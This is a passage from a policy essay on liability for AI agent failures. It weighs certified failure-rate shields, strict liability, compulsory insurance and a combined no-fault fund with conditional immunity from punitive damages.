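Achieving a stated failure rate would not protect a company under any of these bills. Levy and Perl suggest a certified rate could become a legal benchmark, like the levels of risk regulators accept in aviation and medicine, but they leave the details to others.

One argument for such a shield is that a vendor that knew the limit of its liability could more easily price its agent and buy insurance. Another is that current law can punish a company for finding out how often its product fails, as Ford's crash tests illustrate. If good tests protected vendors in court, vendors would have more reason to run them and keep the results. The public could also have a say in the allowed failure rate if an authority set it openly, which would be fairer than letting two companies choose it.

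But a shield leaves the remaining harm with the people who suffer it. In the example, 500 disclosures do $200,000 of harm a year. Compensating everyone in full would add a third to the $600,000 contract, or 20 cents per conversation. If the vendor doesn't pay that, the cost falls on 500 customers who neither chose the agent nor received a discount. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes a similar point in defending strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. It argues that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. It also wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than which requirements they have to meet.

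A certified limit could also weaken a vendor's incentive to reduce failures below it. A vendor with 900 failures a year and immunity for up to 1,000 would save nothing in damages by preventing 500 of them, even if the fix were cheap.

The objection is even stronger when failures come from attacks, because no test can establish next year's failure rate and Levy and Perl's certificate excludes attacks. If a court accepted the certificate as a defence in the injured woman's case, it would be relying on evidence about a different kind of failure. The Institute for Law & AI warned in a statement to senators that existing law already does too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

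Strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it can pay. A vendor with $2 million in assets has the same financial reason to prevent a $50 million disaster as a $2 million one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that compulsory insurance can help, especially for catastrophes that harm outsiders, who can't punish the company by leaving as customers can. Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is standard economics.

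A compromise could separate compensation from punishment. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives: immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and no-fault schemes that pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A law could combine the last two. The vendor would pay each victim's actual losses from an insured fund, whatever its failure rate, so the injured woman would be paid even in a year when the agent failed only 800 times. In return, the vendor would be immune from punitive damages if independent testers had confirmed its rate of accidental failures and checked its access controls. It would lose that immunity if it hid test results or ignored a known attack.
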